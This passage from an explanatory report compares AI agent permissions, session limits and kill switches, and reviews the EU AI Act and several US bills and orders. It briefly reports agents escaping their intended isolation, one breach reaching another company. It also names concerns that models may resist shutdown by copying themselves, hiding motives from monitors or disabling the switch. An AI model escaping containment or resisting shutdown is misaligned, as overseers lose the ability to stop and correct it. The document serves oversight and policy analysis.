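Both incidents strengthened the case for limiting what an agent can do from the start. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, responded to the summer's events by calling for strong safeguards from the outset and real-time oversight, and warned that relying on detection afterwards "will not be enough". AISI now advises evaluators to limit in advance what a model could do outside its task. On this view, a kill switch is mainly for handling mistakes in the permissions.

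Companies that sell kill switches give them more weight. Richard Wainwright of Okta wants the UK government to consider requiring them and said "everyone wants a 'big red button'" for rogue agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Okta also sells tools for managing permissions, so it stands to gain from either approach.

The bound gives one reason to start with permissions. However short the delays are, a stop that follows detection comes after at least one harmful call. Refusing a call blocks it before it runs, without relying on a monitor to detect anything or a person to answer an alert.

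Tightening permissions can also be an easier way to reduce a gradual loss than stopping the agent sooner. With all three controls in place, the invoice agent could draft up to £320,000 after minute 5. Halving the ceiling for each draft to £2,500 lowers that maximum to £160,000, though a person then has to process the larger invoices. Halving the total delay instead, from 635 seconds to about 318, still lets the agent make 53 drafts of £5,000, or £265,000. This would require the monitor to notice the fault in under three minutes instead of eight, which would probably mean more false alarms.

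This advantage depends on the rule of one draft per invoice. If the £5,000 ceiling were the only limit on drafts, either change would halve the maximum from £530,000 to £265,000. The comparison also assumes that the company knows which actions the task needs, as it does for a weekly invoice run.

Such narrow permissions don't work for open-ended tasks such as debugging. Irregular argues that some cybersecurity evaluations need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Removing all outside access would be safer, but it might lead evaluators to seriously underestimate the model. For these tasks, safety has to depend more on the kill switch and the monitor that triggers it.

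OpenAI's incident also shows the risk of relying on permissions alone. The company had meant to isolate its agents, but they got out. Once an agent is outside its boundary, stricter permissions inside the boundary no longer constrain it. The operator then needs a way to stop every related session, and a time limit in case nobody realises they need to be stopped.

A company can decide which control to strengthen by asking how much harm the worst permitted call could do. If a single call could cause an unacceptable loss, the company should narrow the agent's permissions, however fast its kill switch is. If each call could do only a little harm but hundreds could add up to a serious loss, it should weigh a stricter limit on the total against a faster way to stop the agent. For the invoice agent, limiting the total value of drafts is easier, because the gateway can add up the payments without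 recognising which are false.

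## What laws and official guidance require

A company can strengthen the controls on its own sessions at any time, but most of the laws proposed since July target model developers. Politicians also use "kill switch" for stops that differ widely in scope. California Governor Gavin Newsom said the term means "a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

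| What stops | Who can stop it | Effect on the invoice work |
|---|---|---|
| One session | The company running the agent | This run ends and others continue |
| A deployed service | The provider hosting the model | Every customer's agents on that service stop |
| A model everywhere | Everyone who holds a copy, acting together | Every agent using the model stops, at every company |

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that under the bill, officials would order a company to act, and the company would carry out the order on its own systems. The bill would not create a switch for the government to operate. Headlines often blur this distinction, and DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) mentions calls for "a US government kill switch".

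### The EU's stop button

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a stop requirement that doesn't apply yet. Under Article 14, providers must build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt "in a safe state".

The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products also counts as high-risk. An agent that matches supplier invoices probably isn't high-risk, but one that ranks applicants for a job in the finance team would be.

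Reaching a "safe state" requires more than cutting the power, so a provider of a high-risk agent would also need to plan for changes that a stop leaves half-finished.

The Act doesn't set a maximum stop delay or session length. It requires each system to have an intended purpose, but this describes the system's whole job rather than a single task, much like Copty and colleagues' Intent Profile. Providers must assess a system against the Act's requirements before selling it, and this assessment should include the stop procedure. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself.

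These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to National Law Review, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would cover an AI system if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions annually.

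Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, DHS would have to make rules requiring these companies to be able to:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or DHS considers risky
- shut the system down.

The company with the invoice agent is only a customer, so it would have no duties under the bill. Suspending an account comes closest to stopping a session, but it is much less precise. If all ten copies of the invoice agent reached the model through one account, suspending that account would stop all ten.

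The sponsors' summary, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026), says developers would also have to be able to throttle their systems. The bill itself would require DHS only to consider mandating gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving work to an earlier version.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred:

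- something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend
- unintended behaviour killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.

Only the last of these requires any harm, so officials could issue an order without waiting for a disaster. They would still need an actual incident, because a credible risk of one isn't enough.

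The ordered action would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. DHS would then check that the company had complied.

A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the system, so each day of defiance could cost it about two weeks' revenue. For a developer earning a hundred times as much, the maximum daily penalty would equal about three and a half hours' revenue.

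The bill does little to verify in advance that the switch works. DHS would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but its mandatory check would come only after an emergency order. The bill also excuses a technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it, so a company that found out during an emergency that its switch was broken might avoid a penalty by repairing it in that time.

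### Whether the bill covers the July incidents

The wording of Lieu's bill casts doubt on his office's claim that the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face breach. The bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, whereas the bill covers systems offered to others.

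Lawyers could argue that the testing exclusion doesn't cover an agent that has broken into another company, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and the agent has left it. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and the argument wouldn't bring an unreleased model within the bill's scope. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, which may explain why the bill doesn't fit the incident well.

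Congress could fix this by excluding an incident only while its effects stay inside the test environment. Congress would also have to cover models that developers use internally.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, though Lieu will have joined the House Democratic leadership by that point.

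### Two other bills on stopping AI

The Stop Rogue AI Act deals more directly with session controls. The bill, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would have NIST write standards for organisations that have agents on their networks. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026), the standards would explain how to keep a continuous inventory of agents, verify who built and operates each one, detect agents acting outside their approved limits, and revoke an agent's access at any time.

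Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. For other organisations, the standards would be guidance. If the invoice company sold to the government, it might need to give each copy of its agent a verifiable identity, so ten copies would no longer share one service account.

Several of the bill's supporters would benefit commercially. GoDaddy sells internet domain names, and Infoblox, which sells software for managing them, praises the bill for favouring discovery standards built on the domain name system. The standards could still be a good idea, but NIST would need to check that they can also be used to find agents that never register a name.

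Gottheimer's office says he and Lawler introduced the bill on 9 September. A week later, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills that sponsors had announced but not formally introduced.

Republican senator John Kennedy's proposed AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. The developer would decide when to use it, and the government would not get a power like the one Lieu's bill gives DHS. On 16 September, Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill could still go through the normal process.

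None of the three bills had become law by the start of December 2026. WLRN describes a related proposal, the FRONTIER Act, under which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power would cover work inside the laboratory, where both July incidents began, but it would stop a company's development programme rather than a particular agent.

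### California's order

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend possible changes to the state's AI safety laws. One possibility is to require a kill switch for frontier models, the most advanced ones, and to have an independent organisation keep verifying that it works. The order asks only for advice on a kill switch, although many reports say that Newsom ordered one.

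Ongoing verification would fill the largest gap in Lieu's bill. A kill switch that once worked may fail after a change to the login system, and an outside tester running timed drills could discover this before an emergency. The tester would need a standard, such as a maximum stop delay under heavy load, but the order doesn't suggest one.

California also lacks approved organisations to do the work. A law, SB 813, takes effect on 1 January and creates a voluntary framework for them, according to the California State Senate. The order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria they must meet.

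Newsom vetoed a bill containing a kill switch in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Congress might also restrict state mandates. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including outside audits. Broadband Breakfast reports that, according to a November summary from one of the bill's sponsors, more protective state laws would stand, but no revised text had followed.

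### Guidance for organisations that run agents

Official guidance isn't binding, but it is more useful than the bills to a company running an agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in four other countries published in spring 2026, deals mainly with what happens before anyone needs to stop an agent. Its example of a compromised procurement agent supports granting narrow permissions and reviewing them regularly. Its preference for reversible actions supports saving payments as drafts before they are sent.

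The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 deals more directly with stopping agents. It covers emergency shutdown, limits on network access, and separating agents from the servers that run the model. Network limits would have blocked most of the behaviour in AISI's tests. If an agent takes over its own machine, separation keeps it from also controlling the model's servers, so the operator can still use them to cut off its access to the model.

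The October guide from NIST, the NSA and CISA is the most specific about proving that a shutdown mechanism works. It tells operators to test the mechanism before agents resume work after an incident. A company could run the same test before an agent's first session.

### The three controls in the laws and bills

| Text | Permissions tied to a purpose | Session time limit | Stop mechanism | Proof that it works |
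|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An intended purpose for the whole system | None | Required for high-risk systems | Testing before sale |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | None | Required for the largest commercial systems | Audit after an emergency order |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (sponsors' summary) | Standards on approved limits | Not mentioned | Standards on revoking access | Not mentioned |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy's description) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required for advanced models | Not mentioned |
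| California's order | None | None | Under study | Ongoing independent checks, under study |

Laws aimed at model developers understandably set no time limits, because developers can't know how long a customer's task should take. The organisations that the Stop Rogue AI Act addresses do know, so NIST could reasonably add expiry times to its access standards.

### Feasibility and disruption

Critics doubt that these laws could stop the most dangerous systems. One critic of Lieu's bill, quoted by Computer Weekly, calls detection "the real bottleneck" and says that criminals can run open or foreign copies of a model that no US order can reach. The critic also notes that stopping an agent after a cyberattack does not remove its foothold in the victim's network.

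In AISI's incident, noticing the behaviour took far longer than containing it, which supports the point about detection. The bill requires companies to report incidents but not to monitor for them. Lieu partly answered the point about open copies in August, when he argued that closed-weight models, which developers keep on their own servers, were already carrying out unauthorised hacks, according to the Office of Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). A stop order can reach those models but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the law would become less useful if freely available models could do the same damage.

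Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the further problem that capable models may resist shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. Supporters of the bill cite the same behaviour as a reason to pass it, and they may be right, but a legal duty to have a switch helps only if the developer keeps it out of the model's reach. The bill treats interference with a shutdown as grounds for an emergency order, but by then the company may be unable to comply.

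Paul objected in the Senate that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools that analyse prescriptions. He wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study would mean more delay, and has called his bill imperfect but necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

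The revenue and computing thresholds in Lieu's bill largely answer Paul's question about who would have to build a switch, but they don't protect people who depend on a covered model. If DHS orders such a model to stop, a prescription tool that uses it stops too.

Lieu and Moran reply that the response would be graduated, from a slowdown to a full shutdown. DHS would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote the rules. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that controls would speed up adoption, because "brakes are the reason cars go fast". Customers may well prefer a provider that can stop a single faulty account to one that can only stop everyone.

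A mistaken order could stop a service for a week before the company got a first answer from DHS. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would then have five days to answer, with the order in force throughout. If DHS didn't answer, the request would fail and the company would have to go to court.

The invoice company can prepare by arranging a second model provider, which the agent can reasonably switch to if the first shuts down its model. But if the company itself has stopped a session, its gateway must refuse that session's calls, whichever model produces them.
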